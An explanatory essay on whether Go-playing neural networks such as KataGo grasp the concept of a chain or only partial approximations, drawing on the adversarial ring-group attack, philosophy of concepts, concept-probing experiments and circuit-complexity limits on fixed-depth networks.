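# How to test whether a neural network has a concept or only partial approximations to it

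## Go groups and the networks that judge them

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts the millions of numbers inside it until its answers closely match the examples. The network may then have learned the general rule behind the answers, or a collection of narrower rules that agree with the general one in nearly every case. The best-documented example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an openly available Go program, plays far above professional level. When Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced it in July 2026, he took a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. He explained to reporters that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He won the series 2–1, which The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) described as the first official series win by a human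 over KataGo under those conditions. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues had already trained a second program that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, as they report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The second program wins by a trick with a ring-shaped group of stones, but it loses to amateurs, who can see through the trick.

### Chains, liberties and capture

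In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a grid cross. The standard grid has 19 lines each way, and beginners often use 9. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them. At the end, the player who holds more of the board wins.

Capture in Go depends on chains and liberties. Two stones are adjacent if they are next to each other along a line of the board, not diagonally. The formal rules that KataGo implements define connection recursively: two stones of the same colour are connected if they are adjacent, or if one is connected to a same-coloured neighbour of the other. A chain consists of a stone and all the stones connected to it. An empty point next to any stone in a chain is a liberty of the whole chain. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole chain is removed from the board.

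Suppose a 9×9 board is empty except for three black stones at (4,4), (5,4) and (4,5), with each point named by its column and row. The stones form an L-shaped chain. The stone at the corner of the L touches two empty points and each of the others touches three, so counting stone by stone gives eight. But two of the stones touch the same empty point, (5,5), which should be counted only once. The chain therefore has seven liberties, and White needs seven moves to capture it if Black never answers. A person or program counting liberties has to treat the chain as a single object, because adding up the counts for each stone can count a shared point twice.

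If Black adds a fourth stone on (6,5), it touches the L only diagonally, so under the rules it is a separate chain with four liberties of its own. White cannot cut it off, because Black can join the two chains at either (5,5) or (6,4), and if White takes one of those points, Black takes the other. Players therefore treat all four stones as one group, meaning one or more chains of a colour that live or die together. Groups are not part of the rules of capture. A few lines of code can check whether stones form one chain, but whether they form one group depends on what the two players can do next.

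### Eyes and the safety of a group

A group survives for good if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. If a black group has only one eye, one point in size, White can fill all the outside liberties and then play inside the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. If the group has two such eyes, a white stone in either one would have no liberties and would capture nothing. The usual rules forbid such a move, so White can never fill both eyes.

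Under KataGo's rules, a chain is pass-alive if the opponent cannot capture it even when its owner passes every turn. A short algorithm that David Benson published in 1976 determines exactly which chains are pass-alive in any position.

Most groups in an unfinished game are not yet that secure, but players still have to judge them. *Static analysis of life and death in the game of Go* (Chen and Chen, 1999) defines the standard terms. A group is alive if its owner can always prevent its capture even when the opponent moves first, dead if the opponent can always capture it even when the owner moves first, and critical if the outcome depends on who moves first. (The paper calls a chain a block.) These definitions are precise, but they cover every possible sequence of attack and defence. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) cites a proof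 by Crâşmaru that life-and-death problems on large boards are PSPACE-complete. Roughly, this means they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and no known method solves all of them quickly.

So people and programs rely on rules of thumb. Chen and Chen, who each wrote a championship Go program in the years before neural networks, say that their rules have exceptions and that a strict treatment would make the problem too difficult to solve. Under one of their rules, an eye is false if enemy stones hold two of its four diagonal corners, or just one if the eye is at the edge of the board. Away from the edge, when Black has stones on all four sides of an empty point and also holds three of the corners, those corners link the four stones into one chain. If White holds two corners, the four stones are split into two chains. White can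 then threaten to capture one of them, and Black may have to fill the point to save it, which destroys the eye.

The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for groups that form a ring. In a ring, the same two chains can meet at two such points. Each chain then has a liberty at both points, White can fill neither, and the group lives even though the rule counts no real eyes. Players call this shape a two-headed dragon. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that people also misjudge it at first but usually pick up the idea quickly once somebody explains it.

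A group's survival depends on more than its eyes. Two groups that each lack two eyes may enclose each other, and the side that runs out of liberties first loses its stones. The number of literal liberties is a poor guide to who is ahead in this race, because a chain with two liberties can take three moves to capture if the attacker must first protect the stone that will fill one of them. Wu lists several things that matter in a race, including liberties that both sides share, eyes of different sizes, repeated captures of a single stone (ko), and third and fourth groups that join in. These can combine in more ways than any set of examples can cover.

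### How a program such as KataGo plays

KataGo has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes in a position and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before. It then outputs a probability for every possible next move, an estimate of who will win, and a prediction of which player will own each point of the board when the game is over. The ownership prediction plays no part in choosing moves. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) added it because the result of a game alone provides very little information about which part of the board the network evaluated wrongly. It is also useful here because it amounts to a point-by-point prediction of which stones will survive.

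The search then tries moves out. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and asks the network to evaluate each new position. The number of positions it examines before choosing a move is the number of visits. At every branch it follows the move c with the highest score:

score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions already examined after that move, on a scale from roughly −1 for a sure loss to +1 for a sure win. P(c) is the probability the network gave the move, N(c) is the number of visits the move has had, and N is the total number of visits for all the moves at that branch. The second term directs visits to moves that the network rates highly and the search has visited little. After 400 visits to other moves at the branch, an untried move with a probability of 0.2 gets a bonus of 4.4. An untried move with a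 probability of 0.001 gets only 0.022, so the search may not try it for a very long time.

Search makes the network much stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, the KataGo network they attacked was comparable to one of Europe's hundred best players, and that with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than the best humans. But the search relies on the network both to suggest moves and to evaluate the positions they lead to. If the network misjudges a group in every position along a line of play, more visits repeat the mistake until the search looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

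KataGo trained on games it played against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games. It chose its moves with search, and the network learned to predict the moves that search ranked highest and the result of each game. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. By the time of the attack, the project had used more than 15,000 processor-days for training.

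A program that only plays itself mostly encounters positions that its own style leads to. To widen the range, Wu used unusual openings, handicap games, boards from 9×9 to 19×19, and occasional forced departures from the program's preferred move, but large ring-shaped groups remained very rare.

### Convolutions and transformers

KataGo's original network is convolutional. Every point of the board has a list of numbers, and a convolution computes a new list for each point from the old lists at that point and its immediate neighbours, including diagonal ones. The same calculation applies everywhere, so the network can recognise a pattern learned in one corner in the others too. But information spreads slowly across the board. In Wu's design, the first layer reaches two points in each direction, and each later layer extends that reach by one point. The largest network in the original run had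 20 blocks of two such layers, giving a total reach of 42 points, enough to cross a 19-line board and come back. The smallest had six blocks and a reach of 14, so its convolutions could not carry information from one edge to the opposite one.

A chain that crosses the board in a straight line is also the easy case. A network that passes information from stone to stone needs roughly as many layers as the chain has links, and a winding chain can have more links than a straight one. If the chain forms a ring, it has no end where the passing naturally stops.

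Wu reduced the problem with global pooling. At a few layers, the network takes the average and the maximum of some of its values over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. Without this step, training took about 1.6 times as long to reach the same strength. Pooling can show that a feature exists somewhere on the board, or how much of it there is, but the average and the maximum do not by themselves show which stones connect to which.

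A transformer, the design behind large language models, has a central operation called attention, which lets each point draw on every other point, not just its neighbours, within a single layer. An ordinary layer combines its inputs with weights fixed by training, whereas an attention layer computes its weights from each input, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Information from one corner of the board can therefore reach the opposite corner in one layer, if training has produced weights that pick out the right stones. KataGo's developers released transformer networks in summer 2026, and *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. Connecting distant points is probably not a complete solution, though, because the same ring trick beat an earlier transformer-based Go program, according to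 *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the attack.

### What KataGo receives and need not learn

Hand-written code gives KataGo information that a program would otherwise have to work out from the stones, the recent moves and the rules in force. The code examines each position first, including every position in the search, and attaches the results to the points of the board. Wu's paper lists 18 such yes-or-no marks per point.

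| Marks on each point | Number | What the network need not work out |
|---|---|---|
| Point is on the board | 1 | Where the edges are |
| Own stone, opponent's stone | 2 | – |
| Stone in a chain with exactly 1, 2 or 3 liberties | 3 | Small liberty counts |
| Move illegal because it repeats a position | 1 | The repetition rule |
| Last five moves | 5 | Recent history |
| Stones capturable in a ladder, now and on the two previous turns | 3 | The outcome of ladders |
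| Move that catches the opponent in a ladder | 1 | How to start one |
| Pass-alive areas of each player | 2 | Unconditional safety |

A ladder is a forced capture in which each attacking move threatens to take the stones on the next turn. The moves often zigzag across the whole board.

Wu tested how much these aids help by training a version without the liberty, ladder and pass-alive marks and without two small endgame shortcuts. After about two days of training, this version was rated 161 points below the full version, so it would lose about 72 percent of games between them. The full version had reached the same strength in roughly two-thirds of the time. Wu removed all the aids at once, so how much the liberty marks alone contributed is unknown.

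KataGo's input marks every stone in a chain with the whole chain's number of liberties, if that number is three or fewer. If a ring of forty stones is down to two liberties, the input marks each stone with that number, and the network does not have to trace the ring to find it. A correct verdict on a nearly captured chain is therefore no evidence that KataGo has learned to count liberties, and its blunders with rings cannot come from a failure to count to three. Above three the marks stop, so a chain with four liberties looks the same in these inputs as a chain with twenty. The network then has to make its own estimate, several moves before the capture, while there may still be time to prevent it.

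The pass-alive marks similarly narrow the case, because Benson's algorithm works on rings as on any other shape, so a ring with two finished eyes reaches the network already labelled as safe. The open cases are rings with unfinished eyes and rings in a capturing race. Leela Zero, an older program whose input is only the stone positions and whose turn it is, allows a more direct test of counting. Players have found positions in which its network fails to detect that a large chain is one move from capture.

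## What it would take to have a concept

A network can play strong Go and still miss that a large chain is one move from capture. Such a network has clearly learned something about chains. One explanation is that it learned many finite, partial approximations to the concept of a chain rather than the concept itself. Each approximation works for some sizes and shapes, and together they cover nearly everything that comes up in games.

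Researchers often associate this view with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of Wang and colleagues' paper on the Go attack. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, used the Go result to argue that the superhuman performance of deep learning systems "may sometimes be illusory", because they may fail in situations unlike their training data. His argument is about generalisation, and the claim about concepts is stronger.

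The recursive definition of a chain takes two lines and covers chains of every length. But a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of steps on each position, which limits the rules it can apply in full. Training also rewards right answers only on the positions that occur. One part of the network might recognise short straight chains, another bent ones and a third chains along the edge. If these parts cover the usual positions, training does little to replace them with the general rule, and the gaps remain until an opponent finds them.

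Russell (2023) says in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that a language model's apparently original answer may come from blending "nearby" existing answers. His research project, described on Schmidt Sciences' page *Stuart Russell*, aims for systems that know things and reason with what they know. The page gives the example that an AI inventing a gravitational-wave observatory would need to know physics, which it could not learn by looking at billions of observatories.

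In *David beats Go-liath*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus likewise doubted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, "really and deeply understood Go". Such doubts are hard to test until someone specifies what a program might have instead of understanding.

### Four grades of procedure

A lookup table stores an answer for each case it contains and has no answer for any other. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 110 + 5 gives 2. The training set contained 60 percent of the possible pairs. Early in training, the network got nearly all of those pairs right but did badly on the withheld pairs, roughly as a lookup table would.

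A collection of heuristics contains many narrow rules, each right on some inputs. Freeborn cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by memorising the sums or learning the true rules. A comparable rule for counting liberties would be "twice the number of stones, plus two, minus one for each bend". On an open board, it works for any unbranched chain that does not fold back close to itself.

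An approximate algorithm applies one procedure to every case, and the size of its error depends on the procedure's limits. Freeborn fitted a model of Mars's orbit that assumed an ellipse to Tycho Brahe's observations. The model estimated the eccentricity, a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle, at 0.096, against a modern value of about 0.093. To count liberties, an approximate algorithm could start at one stone, mark the neighbouring stones of the same colour, repeat that step ten times, and count the empty points next to the marked stones.

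An exact algorithm gives the right answer on every case in its domain. An exact algorithm for counting liberties in Go marks connected stones until there are no more to add, then counts each neighbouring empty point once. Freeborn's addition network came close to this grade later in training, when its accuracy on the withheld pairs rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. The scores it gave to possible answers had also become organised around the sum of the two numbers, as expected if it was adding.

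The table compares the four ways of counting liberties on an empty board. The rings are square, and the ten-step procedure starts in the middle of a side.

| Procedure | L of 3 stones | Ring of 16 stones | Ring of 40 stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table containing only the L | 7 | No answer | No answer |
| Twice the stones, plus two, minus the bends | 7 | 30 | 78 |
| Marking for ten steps | 7 | 28 | 40 |
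| Marking until no stone joins | 7 | 28 | 76 |

The heuristic is wrong by two on both rings because its "plus two" counts the empty points beyond the two ends of a chain, and a ring has no ends. The ten-step procedure is correct on the smaller ring, but on the larger one it reaches only 21 of the 40 stones.

### Why right answers cannot settle the grade

All four procedures give seven for the L, so somebody who saw only that answer could not tell them apart. The philosopher Saul Kripke posed a general form of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a person who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and define a second operation, "quus":

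x quus y = x + y if both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise

Everything this person has calculated fits both plus and quus, but for 68 and 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus all along. Their past answers cannot settle this. What they would answer if asked does not help much either, since people make mistakes, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime.

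Freeborn describes an experiment in which Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers as examples. The network then worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. The examples fitted the rule "return the same number", but they also fitted endless rules that treat odd numbers differently.

In addition modulo 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and training on 60 percent of them leaves out about 5,100. Each of those could have any of 113 answers, so the number of different functions that fit all the training data is 113 to the power of about 5,100. A researcher can rule out the wrong ones by testing every remaining pair. Testing every position is impossible in Go, because a 19 × 19 board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions.

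Even testing every input would not show how fully a network has a concept, because a lookup table with all 12,769 entries gives the same answers as a procedure that adds. The difference matters once the domain grows. In Go, for example, the rule for chains still works on a 25-line board, which a table of 19-line positions doesn't cover.

One way to choose between procedures that fit the same data is to prefer the shorter description. Freeborn uses a standard version of this idea, under which a hypothesis H captures real structure in data D only if

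L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the length of what it leaves unexplained, and L(D) is the length of the data written out in full. A lookup table gets longer with every case, whereas the instruction to mark stones until no new stone joins stays the same length. The extra length counts heavily against lookup tables but only slightly against quus, which is plus with one extra clause. A short rule can also be wrong, such as one that identifies animals by the background of the photograph, so compression is evidence about the grade but cannot prove it.

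Kripke did not think that looking inside a machine would answer his question, because machines break down and somebody has to decide which outputs count as breakdowns. For Go, the rules determine this. Looking inside KataGo helps us find out which procedure produces its verdicts about chains and on which positions that procedure agrees with the rules. That is enough, so we don't need to establish what KataGo "means" by a chain.

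### Five criteria, tried on the chain

The most obvious criterion is being right on every case in the domain. It suits chains and liberties in Go, because the rules define both exactly and a simple program gets both right. One wrong answer about a ring of stones therefore shows that a procedure is not exact. The criterion suits life and death much less well, because nobody judges every group correctly, and so no professional would count as having the concept of a living group. It is also too weak on its own, because a complete lookup table would pass.

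Philosophers have therefore looked at how a concept combines with others. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint. Someone who can think that *a* is F, and who has the concept of being G, must be able to think that *a* is G. In Go, a player who can judge that a short chain has two liberties, and who can pick out a ring of stones, should be able to judge whether the ring has two liberties. A network that applies "two liberties" correctly only to compact chains would violate the constraint.

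Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument in 1988. They took it to be a fact about human minds that people who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity and argued that it requires thoughts built from reusable parts. From "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris", it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "rabbits" is the same concept both times and not merely a similar one.

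Some tests of systematicity are too easy for a Go network. Convolutions process every part of the board in the same way, so a network that classifies a chain correctly in one place will tend to do so elsewhere. KataGo's input also labels stones as the current player's or the opponent's, not as black or white, so swapping the colours changes little. Success on these tests mostly reflects the programmers' design choices. Changing the length of a chain, or closing it into a ring, is more informative because the design does not guarantee the right result.

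Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), defined concepts by what it takes to possess them. To have the concept "and", a thinker must find it compelling to move from two claims to their conjunction and back, without further argument. A possession condition for "chain" might be the readiness to add any same-coloured stone that touches the chain, however large the chain gets. That readiness has consequences a person can check. Removing a stone from the middle of a straight chain splits it in two, but removing one from a simple ring leaves a single chain.

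Peacocke's condition comes close to what it means to give the right verdict for the right reason. But he was describing thinkers who find inferences compelling, and it is unclear whether anything in a network corresponds to that. A researcher can look for an internal step that adds neighbours and repeats, but this replaces Peacocke's condition with a mechanical one.

Reuse in new tasks is a more practical criterion. Beginners at Go often start with a simpler game in which the first player to capture anything wins. A person who knows what a chain is can switch between the two games after one sentence of explanation. If a network has a single internal representation of chains, the same representation should help it count liberties, predict captures and play the simpler game. Passing this test is weaker evidence if the network was trained heavily on the new task, because it may have learned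 about chains again during that training.

Finally, the concept should play a causal role in the network's output. Finding the information inside the network isn't enough to show this. KataGo's input, for example, already contains small liberty counts, whether or not any later layer uses them.

### Turning Fodor's criteria into tests

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested image-recognition networks against several of these criteria. They started from conditions in Fodor's later work: concepts are mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, serve as parts of thoughts and of other concepts, can be learned, and can be shared between people. They set learning aside as uncontroversial and turned the rest into four tests.

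Their images showed simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy outline. They tested five networks, three of them pretrained on large image collections. Small linear classifiers, called probes, predicted the class or a single attribute from each network's internal activity.

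| Test | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The predicted class changes when a defining attribute changes | About 98 percent correct |
| Reuse | A probe for "vertical" also works in combinations it has not seen | About 75 percent in the hardest setting, higher with more varied examples |
| Modularity | Removing layout from the activity leaves shape and outline readable | Largely passed |
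| Causality | Removing layout stops the system from telling layouts apart | All five failed |

The groundedness result weakened when colour became a misleading clue. Lovering and Pavlick trained networks on images in which 99 percent of each class had the same colour, then tested them on images where colour no longer helped. The three pretrained networks were still right about 75 percent of the time, whereas guessing would be right 5.6 percent of the time.

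The causal failure is odd given the modularity result. After the removal, the probe could no longer detect layout, yet the classifier that named the images still distinguished layouts far better than chance, so it must have used information that the probe missed. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent "horizontal oval" as its own unit, alongside "horizontal" and "oval", and that the classifier might use only the combined unit.

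The removal method may also be to blame. It deleted only the direction in the network's activity that best separated the layouts, and further rounds of deletion damaged the other attributes too. A layer-by-layer check was inconclusive. The attributes became readable before the classes, as expected if the network builds classes from attributes, but the attribute and class mistakes on individual images mostly did not match until the last layer. Lovering and Pavlick therefore treat causality as an open question to revisit with better tools.

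Lovering and Pavlick's three positive results do not carry over easily to Go. A "dax" is defined by a list of attributes that must all be present at once. Lovering and Pavlick point out that their tests leave out concepts that depend on how parts are arranged. A chain depends entirely on arrangement, since the same sixteen stones can form one ring or sixteen separate chains. Telling which they form requires repeating the same step many times.

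### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn accepts much of the evidence for partial approximations and still concludes that networks understand things. On this account, a system understands a property of something if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorising it, if stable links connect the model to the thing, and if the system can use the model to derive roughly correct predictions. Understanding then comes in degrees. It is greater when the model is more compact and when its predictions survive a wider range of irrelevant changes:

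p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

Here p̂ is the prediction that system S makes about situation ω, and π is a change that should not affect the answer. If S is a program that counts a chain's liberties, π could be adding stones in a distant corner. If the count then changes, the program is tracking something other than the chain.

Freeborn's "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that deep learning systems usually acquire real understanding in pieces. Each piece may reflect a true regularity, but the pieces do not follow from a small set of general principles. A network's internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject, and the same units may mix several factors. The network may also rely on clues that happen to work in the training data. Many networks divide their inputs into regions and apply a different linear formula in each, so a small change in the input that crosses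 a boundary can sharply change the result.

Networks can end up with patchworks because a large network can fit the same data in many ways, and training's small steps tend to reach a serviceable patchwork before a unified rule. Once the errors are small, there is little pressure to change the network further. The addition network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions. According to earlier work that Freeborn cites, such networks go on memorising indefinitely without this penalty. Addition modulo 113 also has a simple rule, which the network could represent.

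This account is more specific than the claim that networks never learn concepts, and the addition example counts against that claim if it is meant to cover all networks and all concepts. But Freeborn's standard for understanding is generous. In another example, a network learned the surface of a torus (a doughnut shape) from a formula's values at separate points in space. The reconstructed surface had exactly one hole, and Freeborn counts this as understanding a global property from local information.

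The network had only one shape to fit, though, and a hand-written procedure extracted the surface and counted the hole. The network never had to distinguish shapes with a hole from shapes without one, as a Go player must do with rings. A network can reproduce one ring perfectly without having a general concept of a ring.

For KataGo, Freeborn's hypothesis and the claim about partial approximations both predict good judgment on familiar shapes and abrupt failures elsewhere. They differ mostly over whether to call the result understanding. Evidence can settle their other disagreement, about when a network replaces a patchwork of approximations with a rule, and whether it can do so for a concept like the chain.

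### Errors that people also make

One objection is that people fail these tests too. They lose count and misread long fights, and Wu observed that they misjudge the two-headed dragon when they first see it. Freeborn thinks that much human understanding is tacit and piecemeal. A person can catch a ball without a general theory of motion, but would probably miss it on the moon, where gravity is weaker.

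Linguists usually answer part of this objection with a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Tiredness, distraction and limited memory affect performance. A person who gets a twelve-digit sum wrong may still know how to add, and can usually find the mistake with a pencil and more time. Lovering and Pavlick make the same point about perception, that mistaking a cat for a skunk does not show that someone lacks the concept of a cat. The people they tested often confused clean and fuzzy outlines, which the networks could tell apart.

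Networks deserve the same allowance. Lovering and Pavlick note that even a program with explicit symbols can make errors after training on lopsided data, so an error on an unusual case does not by itself prove that the concept is missing. But if every wrong answer counts as a slip in performance, no behaviour could show that a system lacks a concept.

To keep the distinction useful, a researcher has to name the limited resource in advance and then vary it. If a network fails on a ring because it can follow only so many links, it should do equally badly on an open, winding chain that takes as many steps to trace. If it handles the chain but fails on the ring, the limit on links doesn't explain the failure.

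A test can also vary how much time is available. With more time, a person can trace a ring stone by stone and count its liberties by applying the definition. More search visits may lead KataGo to the right move, but they do not change its network's assessment of the ring.

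## What layered networks can compute and what they learn

A person tracing a ring of stones can take as many steps as the ring requires, but a network has a fixed number of layers, which raises the question of whether it can have the exact concept of a chain. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert answered an early version of this question in *Perceptrons* (1969), a book about the simplest networks that learn.

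### Connectedness and the perceptron

A perceptron classifies a picture using many small detectors, each of which takes input from a few points and outputs 1 or 0. It multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Frank Rosenblatt devised a procedure for adjusting the weights from examples. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) recounts that this procedure always reaches weights that fit the examples if such weights exist. Minsky and Papert later looked for tasks on which no weights would work, and one they found was deciding whether a figure is all in one piece.

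Their argument also applies to Go stones. Suppose black stones form three long rows on lines 1, 3 and 5, and lines 2 and 4 are empty except for two connecting stones, one near the left end and one near the right. Each connecting stone can join either the lower two rows or the upper two, which gives four positions.

| Left connector joins | Right connector joins | One chain? |
|---|---|---|
| Rows 1 and 3 | Rows 1 and 3 | No, row 5 is separate |
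| Rows 3 and 5 | Rows 1 and 3 | Yes |
| Rows 1 and 3 | Rows 3 and 5 | Yes |
| Rows 3 and 5 | Rows 3 and 5 | No, row 1 is separate |

The perceptron's total for the first position is some number s. Moving the left connector up changes the total by some amount a, and moving the right one up changes it by b. If the rows are long enough, no detector covers both ends, so moving both connectors changes the total by a + b. The perceptron gets the first three positions right only if s is not above the threshold and both s + a and s + b are. Both a and b are then positive, so s + a + b is also above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly counts the last position as one chain. More detectors of the same size or more training would not help.

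Minsky and Papert also considered detectors that can look at points anywhere in the picture, as long as each looks at only a limited number. These fail as well once the picture is large enough. Among properties that survive stretching and bending, such a perceptron can compute only those that depend on the number of pieces minus the number of holes. For Go stones of one colour, that number is easy to calculate:

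pieces − holes = stones − adjacent pairs + 2×2 blocks of stones

A plain chain gives 1. The ring of 16 stones has 16 adjacent pairs and no blocks, so it gives 0. This sum equals the number of chains when the board has no rings. But a ring with a single stone inside it also gives 1, although it is two chains. A sum of small local patterns can therefore match the concept of connection on ordinary shapes but fail on rings. This resembles KataGo's failure but does not explain it, because the theorem covers a single layer of detectors and KataGo's network has dozens of layers.

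### A chain that winds across the board

With more layers, a network can combine information from the two ends of a figure, which removes the perceptron's difficulty. In the simplest method, each layer carries out one step of the marking procedure, so the network needs as many layers as the procedure has steps.

Suppose Black fills every odd-numbered row from 1 to 19 and adds one connecting stone between each filled row and the next, alternately at the right and left edges. The 190 stones in the ten rows and the nine connectors form a single winding chain of 199 stones, 198 steps from end to end. Removing any stone except the two at the ends splits the chain, so whether the ends are connected depends on every stone between them.

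A network with 80 successive 3×3 convolutions, about twice as many as in KataGo's largest original network, cannot relay a mark along this chain. Convolutions also cover diagonal neighbours, so the mark could cut across the 18 corners, shortening the path to 180 steps. Relaying marks from both ends until they met in the middle would still take 90 convolutions.

A much faster method doubles the distance at each round. Number the 361 points of the board and write a 361-by-361 table A. The entry for points i and j is 1 if they hold adjacent stones of the same colour or if i and j are the same point, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the table by itself gives

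(A²)ᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁A₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂A₂ⱼ + … + Aᵢ,₃₆₁A₃₆₁,ⱼ

This sum is positive exactly when some point is within one step of both i and j, so the positive entries of A² mark all the pairs within two steps of each other. Each further squaring doubles the number of steps covered. Seven squarings cover 128 steps, which is too few for the winding chain, and eight cover 256. Eight are enough for every chain on a 19-line board, because a shortest route through a chain never touches itself, and no such route on that board can contain more than 253 stones.

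Each squaring takes about 47 million multiplications by the ordinary method, whereas a simple program can trace the winding chain in a few hundred steps. The doubling method requires far more calculation but very few rounds, which suits networks because they do many calculations at once in each layer. A convolutional network is poorly suited to this method because it cannot fetch information directly from a distant point. It could gather information about the whole board at every point within 18 layers and do the squarings there, but each point would need an impractically long list of numbers.

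On a board of fixed size, a large enough network can determine exactly which stones are connected, in principle even by storing every position in a lookup table. So if KataGo misjudges rings, the cause is the method its network learned or the network's limited size, not a mathematical impossibility.

### What fixed depth rules out

Because attention reaches the whole board in one layer, counting steps doesn't give a minimum depth for a transformer. Computer scientists instead compare transformers with circuits. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when at least half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

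Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, build on their earlier proof that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and ordinary limits on numerical precision. It follows that no such transformer can solve a problem outside TC0 for inputs of every length.

TC0 lies within a class called NC1, which lies within another called L. NC1 allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, with only two inputs per gate. L contains every problem that a program can solve with working memory that grows only with that logarithm. Deciding whether two points in an arbitrary network of two-way links are connected is among the hardest problems in L. If a fixed-depth transformer could always do it, TC0 and L would be the same class. Few researchers believe they are, but nobody has proved that they differ.

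Go is a special case because stones link only to their neighbours on a grid. Allender and colleagues showed in *Planar and Grid Graph Reachability Problems* (2009) that deciding whether two points on a grid are connected is at least as hard as every problem in NC1. They left open whether it is as hard as every problem in L. The limit on fixed-depth transformers for Go chains on boards of any size therefore depends on the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

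Results of this kind also depend on the type of attention and, as *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes, on how a model encodes positions and how precise its numbers are. If each attention head must pick a single position, a transformer of fixed depth falls into a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd). Connection on a grid is at least as hard as parity, so such a transformer cannot decide it on boards of every size. Practical transformers average over many positions, so this proof doesn't apply to them.

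| Limit | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A perceptron with small detectors cannot decide connectedness | Proof |
| A fixed-depth transformer whose heads each pick one position cannot decide connection on boards of every size | Proof |
| A fixed-depth transformer with averaging attention cannot do so either | Unproved assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ |
| The same transformer cannot decide connection in arbitrary two-way networks | Unproved assumption that TC0 and L differ |

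*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) takes a separate approach, relating transformer layers to rounds of messages among many parallel machines, each with a small memory. In this setting, every known method of deciding whether a graph with few links is connected needs a number of rounds that grows with log n, where n is the number of points. Researchers conjecture that no faster method exists and derive other limits from this conjecture. The standard hard case is telling one large ring of points from two rings half its size.

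### Unproved assumptions after the proofs of 2026

There is less reason to trust an unproved assumption than there was a year ago. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that for some problems computers can do little better than try nearly every possible answer. Hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Ryan Williams, a leading complexity theorist, had publicly doubted it for years.

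None of the other results from that autumn separates TC0 from NC1. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that both companies published a proof on 23 November that VP and VNP differ. That proof is about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication, without threshold gates. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Williams and Or Zamir noticed another result in an OpenAI paper on matrix multiplication. They read its proof as showing that unrestricted circuits that check a list for duplicates need at least n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive a. Separating TC0 from NC1 would instead require a problem in NC1 for which threshold circuits of any fixed depth must grow faster than every power of n.

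OpenAI's October release also reduced the computation needed to multiply large matrices, which thezvi lists among the main results in *New Math from OpenAI*. Each squaring of a very large table therefore takes less computation, but the number of squarings stays the same, so the result doesn't affect depth.

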